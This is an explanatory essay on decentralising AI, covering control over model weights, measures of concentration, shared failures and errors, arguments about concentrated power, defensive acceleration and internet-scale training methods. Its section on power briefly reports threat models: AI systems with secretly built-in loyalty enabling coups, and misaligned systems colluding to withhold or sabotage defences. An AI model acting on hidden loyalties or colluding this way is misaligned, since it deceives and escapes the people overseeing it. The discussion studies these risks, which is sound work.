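# Decentralisation in AI: which forms improve access and resilience, and what they cost in safety

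## What decentralisation means and where in AI it can occur

Decentralisation in artificial intelligence (AI) means spreading control over AI systems among several independent parties, so that none of them can alone decide how a system works or stop it. In most leading systems, by contrast, one company trains the model, sets the terms of use and can withdraw the service. Start-ups, volunteer projects and governments have tried to build alternatives, for reasons that include privacy, price and unease about depending on a handful of firms. Chandola and Sarma write in *Democratising AI* (2026), a collection from the think tank Observer Research Foundation, that Indian policy aims both to make AI widely accessible and to keep any single player from monopolising it. An arrangement may serve one of these aims but not the other.

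### Weights, training and release

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and they hold what the model has learned. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by over 100 experts, distinguishes two main stages of training. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the resulting base model for particular uses, partly by rewarding good answers. According to the report, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The processing power required is called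 compute, and researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Each use takes far less compute than training, but every request requires inference, so a service needs chips and electricity for as long as it operates. Training and inference can take place on different continents under different owners, because only the model's weights and the software to run them have to be transferred.

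Control of a model therefore depends largely on who may hold that file. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) strictly defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A closed model stays on the machines of its developer or a licensed host, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface.

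Publishing a model's weights does not by itself make the model open source in the usual software sense. A model also includes training code, documentation and training data, and a developer can publish some of these and withhold others, which is why the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* treats openness as a spectrum. Weights can also become public without the developer's consent. In 2023 Meta restricted the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers and others it vetted case by case. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) reports that a week later the weights had leaked and anyone could download them from a file-sharing network.

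### Four places where parties can share control

Development is the making of the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses the example of INTELLECT-1, a language model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on chips from many contributors. Models of this kind had about ten billion weights and were trained on machines on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. No contributor needed a data centre large enough for the whole job.

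Several organisations can train one model together while each keeps its own data. In federated learning, hospitals, for example, can each train a copy of the model on their own patients' records and send only the changes in the weights to a server. The server combines these changes and sends back an updated model.

Governance covers the rules on what a model may do, who may use it and when its developer releases it. Seger and colleagues describe how Meta tested what they call representative deliberation, first in national and transnational trials and later in a near-global one. In representative deliberation, a panel drawn by lot to mirror the population questions experts, debates and makes recommendations. Control shifts only to the extent that the company has to follow those recommendations. If it may ignore them, the same people still make the decisions, although more people have been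 heard.

Deployment means running the finished model. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in 2022, runs on the graphics cards of ordinary home computers, and anyone who accepts the terms can download and modify it. Users who have a copy can keep using it if Stability AI closes.

One form of decentralisation can occur without the others. Stability AI spread deployment very widely when it released Stable Diffusion, but it alone made the decision to do so. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, defended the release by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues observe that he did not address how, or by whom, such a decision should be made.

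### Why the word misleads

The vocabulary of decentralisation is older than modern AI and comes from the design of communication networks. In *On Distributed Communications*, written at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Baran (1964) asked how several hundred stations could stay in contact after an enemy attack, and compared three networks. The centralised network is a star in which every message passes through a single hub, so losing that hub ends all communication. The "decentralized" network joins several stars into a larger star, with an extra link that forms a loop. It does not always depend on one point, but losing a few hubs can still destroy communication. The distributed network is a mesh in which each station connects to several neighbours, so stations can route messages around damage.

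Baran measured survivability as the percentage of stations that escaped destruction and could still reach the largest group of survivors. In simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations, a mesh with only about three times the minimum number of links kept nearly all its surviving stations connected, even after very heavy damage.

On Baran's scale, a "distributed" network is the most robust, and a "decentralized" one falls between distributed and centralized. The scale doesn't depend on ownership, so a single army could own every station in a distributed network. In current AI usage, the emphasis has shifted to location. A system is distributed if its parts are in several places, whoever controls them, so a company that trains one model across ten data centres has a distributed system under its complete control. Kryś and colleagues separate control from location by asking how many parties contribute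 to a training run and how many locations house the computers.

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised: Grok 3, by xAI | Distributed: GPT-4.5, by OpenAI |
| **Several parties** | No example known to Kryś and colleagues | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 |

This distinction is not yet standard. Bengio and colleagues group "distributed compute" with decentralised training, as ways of making several processors, servers or data centres work together. That is reasonable for a reader interested in technical efficiency, since both rely on similar methods for training over slow connections, but it doesn't show whether one firm could end the project. Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training strictly, as having no central coordinating entity at all, and concede that no training protocol had fully reached that state by mid-2025. INTELLECT-1 is in its corner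 of the grid because of who supplied the computers, not because it meets this definition.

Describing a system by its locations and parties is still too coarse when the system does several things at once. Kersic and Turkanovic (2024), in *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence*, class ordinary federated learning as distributed AI under a centralised server, while much other writing calls it decentralised because the data never leaves its owners. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first refers to the server and the second to the data.

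*Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) requires anyone who calls a system decentralised to name two things: the function in question, such as holding data or combining updates, and an "anchor", the respect in which centres of control count as separate, such as ownership or authority. It then defines two counts. λ is the number of points in the network where the function takes place, and μ is the number of separate centres, under the chosen anchor, to which those points belong. A function is distributed if λ is greater than 1, and decentralised with respect to the anchor if μ is greater than 1.

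Their main example is a federated system of four clients and one server. Each client holds and owns its share of the data, so λ = 4 and, with ownership as the anchor, μ = 4. Local training takes place at the same four points under four authorities, so both counts are again 4. Only the server combines updates, so both counts for aggregation are 1. The system is decentralised in its data and local training but centralised in its aggregation, and Szeląg and colleagues class it as "partially decentralised". They then replace the single server with three. If three organisations run one each, aggregation becomes decentralised as well, but if one organisation runs all three, λ rises to 3 while μ stays at 1.

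The method depends on an accurate list of centres. A network diagram does not show common ownership, shared passwords or collusion, as Szeląg and colleagues acknowledge, and their default rule treats every point as independent unless the analyst has declared otherwise. Failing to find a common owner can therefore be mistaken for proof that none exists. The threshold is a second difficulty. Suppose two companies each hold half of a model's weights and the model cannot run without both halves. Ownership of the weights has two centres, so the test is met, but either company can stop the model alone. Anyone who depends on the model is in a weaker position than if they relied on one company, because there are now two that might fail. Control is decentralised in the fuller sense only if the remaining members can carry on without any one of them.

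### Access, resilience and a say in decisions

People usually want decentralisation for its promised benefits, most often access and resilience. Access is the practical ability of people, firms and states to use, adapt or build capable AI, given its price, hardware requirements, supported languages and permissions. Resilience is the ability to keep a useful AI service, or regain it quickly, when a provider, supplier, network or government cuts it off.

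Decentralisation does not by definition improve access or resilience. A single company can widen access by offering a cheap service in many languages, and five laboratories that share control of a model could still refuse it to everyone else. Free model weights help little where people lack the hardware or an internet connection. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. They report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These gaps have many causes besides the number of companies that control AI.

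Resilience depends on whether the parts fail separately. Baran (1962) wrote in *On Distributed Communications Networks* that spare elements can increase reliability exponentially, provided that the disturbances hitting each of them are more or less statistically independent. Suppose four services are each down 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all four are down together one hundred-millionth of the time (0.01⁴). If all four rely on a supplier that is down 0.5 per cent of the time, its outages take them all down at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A user then loses everything at least 0.5 per cent of the time, and adding more services with the same supplier does not lower that minimum.

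"Democratisation" often stands in for decentralisation in this debate, and it has the same trouble with multiple meanings. The volume that Chandola and Sarma edited has both words in its full title. Seger and colleagues sorted the statements of AI companies and found four senses:

- Wider use means that more people can operate the tools, through lower prices or simpler interfaces.
- Wider development means that more people help to build them. The language model BLOOM, which the company Hugging Face coordinated and the French government funded, drew on more than 1,000 volunteers and works in 46 languages.
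- Wider sharing of profits means that the money reaches people beyond the owners, by taxation, say, or through a "windfall clause" that binds a firm to give away part of any extraordinary profit.
- A wider say in decisions means that the people whom AI affects help to settle how others build, use and release it.

The first three senses concern what people receive or may take part in. The fourth concerns power over the other three, and it can conflict with them. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery tool. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain from operating it, and it can also find new poisons, so a public with a real say might well vote to restrict the tool and distribute the medicines instead. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance comes first, because wider use or development is desirable only if those affected would want it. This conclusion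 relies heavily on a process that hardly exists at the global level. They acknowledge that the authority of national institutions ends at the border, and that participants in open consultations are self-selected and so represent nobody in particular.

Kersic and Turkanovic write that democratising AI will be nearly impossible without decentralisation. This is convincing if democratisation means sharing decisions, since a company that makes every decision itself has by definition shared none. It is much less convincing if democratisation means widening use, which a single cheap provider can do, or sharing profits, which a state can tax wherever they arise.

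### Measuring how concentrated control is

Szeląg and colleagues propose testing whether there is more than one centre. This test does not distinguish an even split from one in which a single party holds 99 per cent. Three common measures take the size of the shares into account.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to assess mergers, is the sum of the squared percentage market shares: H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ². A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and n equal providers score 10,000/n. Squaring gives large shares extra weight. Four providers with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, so the market is as concentrated as one with three and a third equal providers.

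The Gini coefficient measures inequality among those who hold something. It is the average difference between all pairs of holders, including each holder paired with itself, divided by twice the average holding. It is 0 when all holdings are equal and close to 1 when one holder among many has everything. For the four providers, the average difference is 12.5 points and the average share is 25, so the coefficient is 12.5/(2 × 25) = 0.25.

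The smallest controlling coalition, or Nakamoto coefficient, is a measure from the study of blockchain networks. It is the smallest number of parties who could take control if they acted together or if an attacker captured them. With a simple majority as the threshold, the four providers score 2, because the largest has only 40 per cent and the top two have 70. The score depends heavily on the threshold. If one third of the votes were enough to block a decision, the largest provider could do so alone, and the score for blocking would be 1.

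All three figures change once the count moves from the companies that sell the service to the companies whose computers they rent.

| Who counts as the controlling party | Shares (per cent) | Herfindahl-Hirschman index | Gini coefficient | Smallest majority coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four providers, each independent | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Two clouds: one hosts the two largest providers, the other hosts the rest | 70, 30 | 5,800 | 0.20 | 1 |
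| One cloud hosts all four | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |

The customers and the four brands are the same in every row. In the last row, a single landlord can shut down the whole market, although a survey of providers would still report an index of 3,000 and a coalition of two. The Gini coefficient misleadingly falls to zero when control becomes total, because there are no other holders to compare with the only one. It is useful for measuring inequality among a large and fairly stable set of participants, but not for judging how many of them are independent.

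Szeląg and colleagues criticise measures of this family for recording what each party holds but not who depends on whom. They propose two scores, each from 0 to 1. Imperviousness reflects how many links someone would have to cut to isolate a participant. Void Tolerance falls when the loss of a point that performs the function would cut off other parts of the network. In their federated system with one server, data has a Void Tolerance of 1, since no client's departure cuts off another client. The server's failure would halt the joint training, but because the server holds no data, it affects only the score for aggregation, which is 0. Averaged over the three functions, the single-server design scores 0.67, the same as the design with three independent servers. For resilience, the lowest of the separate scores is a better guide than the average, because a service that needs all three functions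 stops when any one of them does.

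## Theoretical arguments for and against spreading control

There are two main arguments for decentralising AI. The first is that independent providers rarely fail at the same time, so users who can choose among them seldom lose service. The second is that a few people with sole control of very capable AI could gain too much power over everyone else. The main argument against decentralising is that the more people or organisations have a dangerous capability, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it.

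### Redundancy

Extra providers protect users only against failures that the providers don't have in common. Suppose a hospital can switch quickly between several AI providers, and the others can handle the extra load when one fails. Each provider is down for a fraction p of the time because of its own faults, and something they all rely on, such as a cloud company, is down for a fraction c.

With n providers, the share of time with no service at all is

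c + (1 − c)pⁿ

Three providers that are each down 1 per cent of the time and share nothing are all down together one time in a million. The table shows how a shared dependency that fails 0.5 per cent of the time changes the time without service in a year:

| Providers | No shared dependency | Shared dependency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 131 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 45 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 44 hours |
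| 10 | effectively none | 44 hours |

Adding a second provider removes about two-thirds of the downtime, and adding a third saves less than an hour a year. Halving the failures of the shared supplier would save 22 hours. Quick switching can cause a shared failure, because a provider that suddenly receives all of a rival's customers may fail under the load.

### Shared errors

Systems can also fail together while they are all running, by making the same mistake. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study the extreme case, in which competing organisations rely on one algorithm. They prove that a shared algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than the human judgement it replaces. This harm can occur in normal conditions, whereas the usual worry about monoculture, which comes from farming, is that a single pathogen can destroy a uniform crop.

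In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. A firm can draw up its own list, using human judgement, or buy an algorithm's list, which is the same for every customer. If both buy the algorithm's list, the second firm to choose gets the algorithm's second-ranked candidate, so an error in the list can make both hires worse. A firm with its own list assesses the remaining candidates independently.

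The firm that chooses second does better with its own human list if the algorithm is only as accurate as human judgement, and better with the algorithm if it is almost perfect. Somewhere in between, the algorithm is more accurate than people, but a firm whose rival uses it gains nothing by using it too. At that level of accuracy, if both firms use the algorithm, the combined quality of their two hires is U_H + U_AH, where U_H is the expected quality of the first choice from a human list and U_AH is that of the second choice from a human list after a rival has used the algorithm. If both firms use human lists, the total is U_H + U_HH, which is higher because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. With a slightly better algorithm, each firm does best by using it whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it.

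The theorem shows that such levels of accuracy exist, but not that they are common. If an algorithm is accurate enough, it is still the better choice even when everyone uses it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on how much welfare a hiring market with shared advice can lose. It concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models.

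A small average loss can still fall entirely on a few people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate that independent failures would produce:

H = (observed rate of failure by all k systems) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here fᵢ is the failure rate of system i, and H is 1 when joint failures are no more common than they would be by chance. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of applicants, both would wrongly refuse 1 per cent of applicants by chance. If both wrongly refuse 4 per cent, H is 4. For the three AI providers with a shared dependency, H is about 1,500.

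Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models on credit records and US census data. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. The two groups had almost identical error rates, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. In a test with photographs of faces, models trained from scratch on one dataset had more failures in common than models adapted from a shared base. Bommasani and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suspect that the models trained from scratch had all picked up the quirks of that dataset. In tests on text, joint failures were most common when the researchers left the base model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. Adjusting fewer than 0.1 per cent of the base model's weights reduced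 joint failures about as much as retraining all the weights. Products built on the same open-weight model may therefore share fewer failures than their common origin suggests.

Conversely, models from different companies can make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, against 33 per cent for random choice among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent against 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although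 Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Random choice is a low standard of comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of the agreement may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues still found practical effects when they simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked people independently, 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable.

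The result changes when firms compete for staff. In a second simulation, each firm had one vacancy and each applicant could accept one offer. Applicants who found work got jobs closest to their preferences when every firm used the same model, because they had several offers to choose from. Employers did best with the latest model from each of several companies. These models resembled each other more than a random selection did, but they were also more accurate. The newest date from 2024, so the exact figures are old. The trade-off between accuracy and variety probably still applies, so a less accurate model is not worth using merely because it is different.

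A second provider protects better against an outage than against a mistake, because its model may make the same mistake. Using one model to check another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, the markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked as correct wrong answers that they would have given too.

### Concentrated power

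The political case for decentralisation begins with the fact that rulers and employers need other people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue roughly as follows:

1. States and companies treat ordinary people well partly because they depend on their work, taxes and military service.
2. AI will eventually do almost all of this work better and more cheaply.
3. Capital and control over AI will then matter far more than labour.
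4. The people who hold them will lose their main incentive to invest in everyone else, who will have little left to bargain with.

The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of states that live on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. The comparison is suggestive, but resource wealth doesn't always lead to neglect. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy with generous public services, probably because it already had strong institutions. *The Intelligence Curse* also calls for better institutions, but warns that they won't be stable if they conflict with the incentives of the powerful. It therefore proposes spreading AI widely, first as tools that make people more productive and later through broad ownership of the AI economy.

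That plan needs time. In April 2025, Drago and Laine expected AI to take almost seven more years to manage month-long tasks. They based this on measurements by the evaluation group METR, in which the length of task AI could complete doubled every seven months. They thought technical breakthroughs would very likely shorten the wait, but that AI would take longer to manage vague tasks requiring a lot of context than the clearly defined software tasks METR had measured.

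Publishing a model's weights is at most a partial answer to Drago and Laine's problem. If AI makes human labour unnecessary, giving workers a free copy of a model does not make them any more necessary. The copy improves their position if it comes with a share in the chips, land or companies that earn money from AI, or if it helps people organise and defend themselves.

AI could also make it easier to seize power suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that anyone seizing a state has so far needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to cooperate, but that AI systems could replace them. The danger is greatest if those systems are loyal to one leader, if someone has secretly built a loyalty into them, or if a small group has sole access to the most capable ones. This is a good argument for giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems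 and the right to inspect them. It is a weaker argument for publishing the weights, because a few overseers might be enough and a hidden loyalty would remain in every published copy, although more people could then look for it.

People might also lose influence without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, also from 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they have needed people to function. As AI takes over more roles, this dependence weakens. Kryś and colleagues cite this work in support of wider access to AI. Yet competition drives much of the process, because a firm that keeps people in jobs AI could do more cheaply loses business to one that doesn't. Dividing AI among thousands of rivals would not remove this competitive pressure and might well increase it.

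### Many holders

The case against spreading control assumes that AI can give its holders the means to cause a catastrophe, that a small proportion of them would do so through malice or carelessness, and that nobody could stop them in time. If all of this is true, catastrophe becomes almost certain as the number of holders grows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* in 2019. He imagined a world in which anyone could build a nuclear weapon from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would use one, and ordinary policing could not prevent it. He argued that further research might eventually uncover a technology like that.

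If each of N holders independently has a probability q of causing a catastrophe over some period, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each of 1,000 holders independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 100 holders it is 9.5 per cent, and with 5,000 it is 99.3 per cent.

Assuming that the holders' risks are independent raises the estimated total risk. Suppose instead that the model has a 10 per cent chance of being able to help build a catastrophic weapon, and that each holder has a 1 per cent chance of using it that way if it can. Each holder's overall chance is still 0.1 per cent, but the total risk is only about 10 per cent, because no holder can cause a catastrophe if the model can't help. Correlation lowers the risk here because a single misuse is enough for disaster and further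 ones add less harm, whereas it raises the risk for the hospital, which loses service only if every provider fails.

The formula also assigns a hobbyist with a downloaded file the same chance as a state laboratory. If only ten of the 1,000 holders have the skill and equipment, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance, the total risk is about 1 per cent. But if those ten have a 10 per cent chance each, the total risk is 65 per cent, even though the average across all 1,000 is still 0.1 per cent. The risk is high in that case, but governments could concentrate on ten holders instead of watching everyone.

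Finally, the 63 per cent figure applies only if no defence stops an attempt. If defences have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the risk falls to 9.5 per cent. If the number of holders then grows tenfold, the defences have to stop 99 per cent of attempts to keep the risk at that level.

A fair comparison must also include the risk from a single holder. That risk is 0.1 per cent only if sole control creates no temptations of its own, and the power-concentration argument is that it does. If a monopolist had a 5 per cent chance of causing an equally bad outcome, 50 holders at 0.1 per cent each would be slightly safer.

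Spreading control can cause harm even when everyone means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider a group in which any member can take an irreversible step alone. Each member estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and the most optimistic estimate determines whether it is taken. Suppose five laboratories hold the same model, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish its weights. The chance of a mistaken release is about 67 per cent if any laboratory can publish alone, but about 6 per cent if a majority must agree.

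| Rule | A harmful release goes ahead | A beneficial release does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory can publish | 67 per cent | 0.03 per cent |
| Three of the five must agree | 5.8 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
| All five must agree | 0.03 per cent | 67 per cent |

A single laboratory would make either mistake 20 per cent of the time. Five laboratories deciding by majority would make both mistakes much less often, but if any of the five could act alone, they would be much worse at preventing harm. The number of parties therefore matters less than whether one of them can act without the others. Decentralised governance can require the parties to agree, but publishing the weights permanently gives every holder the power to act alone.

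Central control strong enough to stop every holder would have another drawback. Bostrom illustrated what it might involve with a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears around the neck to send sound and video to AI monitors. *The Intelligence Curse* treats such schemes as the likely result of a catastrophe and cites the Soviet Union, where a supposedly temporary dictatorship gave Stalin enormous power. It also notes that PauseAI, which campaigns for global control over AI training, concedes that centralisation might make a takeover more likely. The Soviet example is a good reason not to assume that a temporary authority will dissolve itself, though one case does not prove that every central authority would abuse its position.

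### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposes to reduce the danger from each holder without reducing the number of holders. He introduced the idea in an essay that Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls it "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technologies that protect people, preferably ones that don't give more power to a central authority.

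Buterin's main premise is that free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he argues, people fight until the strongest rules, or they accept a permanent protector. Anyone who wants decentralisation to last therefore has a reason to invest in defence. Cleaner indoor air slows a new disease regardless of who made it, and sewage tests can reveal an outbreak early. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification, can remove weaknesses that attackers might use. In the calculation for 1,000 holders, such measures reduce the share of attempts that succeed.

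The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that AI far beyond human ability might arrive within about six years, before the defences are ready, so governments may also have to slow dangerous work. He first suggests legal liability for users, companies that offer or develop AI, and owners of any equipment an AI hijacks. This would encourage all of them to take care, but it would do little to restrain militaries or anonymous users who cannot pay damages.

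If liability rules were not enough, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies all signed a weekly authorisation. Each authorisation would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own military.

This is a central off switch even though three bodies hold it, because any one of them could stop all the chips by refusing to sign. The switch would be useful against an AI that was out of control. But every provider that used such chips would depend on all three bodies, and a political dispute or cyberattack at one of them could interrupt every provider. Buterin accepts that both liability and the switch are stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

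Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, discussed a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and brings either utopia or annihilation by 2030. He argued that defence should rely more on "armoring the sheep", or protecting potential victims, than on hunting down attackers. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that this is preferable where possible, but replied that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot give everyone body armour. He thinks the most powerful AI systems at any time have to be aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals people intend, but that aligning weaker systems may be less critical.

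Abram Demski commented on Kokotajlo's post that AI would design the new defences. If the best systems were misaligned and worked together, they could withhold a crucial defence or design it badly. Even having hundreds of leading companies might not prevent this, Demski argued, because they would train their models with similar methods and data. The shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured make this more plausible, but picking the same wrong answer in a test is very different from sharing a hidden goal.

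Much of the dispute depends on how far ahead the leading developer is. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead would let a misaligned system defeat an aligned rival's defences. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, replied that six months matter little if a takeover depends on physical infrastructure that takes years to build. He also saw this as a reason not to merge all development into one project, since the world might be safe if just one laboratory solved alignment. Kokotajlo does not want a single dominant AI either, and prefers international regulation. He also accepts that longer timelines leave more room for defence.

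Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, raised a simpler objection when he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions caused by AI. The example shows that useful defences don't get built just because they are possible. They also need funding, and Buterin concedes that decentralised projects often lack a business model. His proposal therefore depends on new ways to fund public goods, and he admits that existing ones tend to reward popularity or personal connections.

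### What each argument predicts

The arguments lead to different expectations about what happens as more parties gain control over AI.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Users with several providers keep their service when one fails, but lose it when a shared supplier fails | Users with several providers lose service just as often as users with one |
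| Shared errors | Models from different companies miss the same cases, and better models do so more often | A second company's model catches most of the first one's mistakes |
| Concentrated power | Where only weights spread, the owners of chips and capital keep most of the income and the decisions | People who hold only weights gain lasting influence over prices, rules or releases |
| Many holders | Serious harm rises with the number of capable holders, beyond what other tools would have allowed | Dangerous capabilities spread widely and harm does not rise |
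| Defensive acceleration | Protection spreads quickly enough to keep successful attacks down as holders multiply | Attackers benefit from new models long before defenders can respond |

A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence against the many-holders argument. Even if the total risk of catastrophe were 5 per cent a year, the chance of three years in a row without one would be 86 per cent. Smaller incidents and tests of what models enable people to do are more informative.

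## Demonstrations of training a model across many owners' computers

If people without a data centre could train a large model together over the internet, more people could help build AI, and a project could continue even if any one participant left. Several companies have tried this since 2024. Two runs in 2026 were open to anyone whose hardware met the requirements. They produced working models but relied on central services that the participants did not control.

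### Why training normally needs fast links

At each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, which shows how to adjust every weight. To speed this up, developers give each of many machines a copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The machines then average their gradients so every copy gets the same adjustment. A gradient contains one number per weight, so it is about as large as the model. No machine can begin the next step until it has the average.

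Data centres have special networks for this traffic. According to *Agora* (2026), a report by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues from the company Pluralis Research, chips in the same machine exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate machines exchange tens of gigabytes. A home connection that uploads a few hundred megabits per second is about a thousand times slower than the links between machines. A step that takes less than a second in a data centre would take tens of minutes over such a connection, even for a model with a few billion weights.

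For larger models, the delay becomes prohibitive. The gradient of a model with 72 billion weights takes up 288 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight. Uploading it once at 110 megabits per second would take nearly six hours, and uploading a gradient at each of 100,000 steps would take more than 60 years.

Ordinary training also depends on reliable machines. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta controlled a stable set of machines, so it could replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy. In a volunteer network, someone may leave every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would make little progress.

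A single owner can avoid most of these problems by paying for better links, even between distant sites, though the resulting system is distributed rather than decentralised. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. The networking company DriveNets (2026) joined two of the operator WhiteFiber's clusters, 52 miles apart, with a 111.2-terabit-per-second connection, about a million times as fast as a 110-megabit-per-second upload. Large operators spread out because one site may not have enough power, cooling or space, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

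### Exchanging updates less often

Groups that cannot buy such links have to send less data. The method DiLoCo, which dates from 2023, does this by letting each participant work alone for many steps. A round has four stages:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy on different text for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each calculates how far its weights have moved from the starting point.
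4. The participants average these changes, apply the result to the shared model and begin again.

If a round has 100 local steps, the participants exchange data once instead of 100 times. But their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and changes that suit one participant's text may conflict with changes that suit another's. Longer rounds can therefore produce a worse model.

Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It also rounded the numbers sent between machines to 8 bits. At its peak, the run used 14 machines, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each round took about 38 minutes of training and 8.3 minutes of communication, so the chips were training 82 per cent of the time.

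INTELLECT-1 showed that a training run of this size could be done over the internet, but the model was weak. It scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing would score 25 per cent. LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model that Meta trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7 per cent. A later project, Psyche Consilience, trained a model four times as large as INTELLECT-1, but a version from its first run scored 24.2 per cent, no better than guessing. Both projects accepted only approved participants, so control over who could contribute remained central.

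### Sending only the largest changes

SparseLoCo keeps DiLoCo's long rounds and makes each message smaller. Each participant sends only the largest changes, heavily rounded, and stores whatever it leaves out for use in later rounds.

Let θ be the shared weights at the start of a round and θᵣ the weights of participant r after its local steps. The participant also has a store, eᵣ, of changes left over from earlier rounds. It calculates its new change, the message it will send and the new contents of its store:

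Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

mᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ))

eᵣ′ = βeᵣ + Δᵣ − mᵣ

Top-k keeps the k values furthest from zero and sets the others to zero, and Q rounds the survivors to a few bits. The number β, slightly below 1, makes old leftovers fade. All R participants then update the shared model in the same way, with α controlling the size of the adjustment:

θ′ = θ − α(m₁ + … + m_R)/R

The store matters because many useful changes are small but consistent. Suppose a change must reach about 1 to be among the largest, and one weight moves by 0.3 in the same direction every round. With β at 0.95, its pending change grows from 0.3 to 0.59, then 0.86, then 1.11, and the participant sends it in the fourth round. Without a store, the participant would never send it. Some information can still be lost when β is below 1, although Lidin and colleagues describe the method as avoiding any loss. With β at 0.95, a steady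 change can build up to at most 20 times its size in one round (1/(1 − 0.95)), so a change of 0.04 per round would never reach the threshold.

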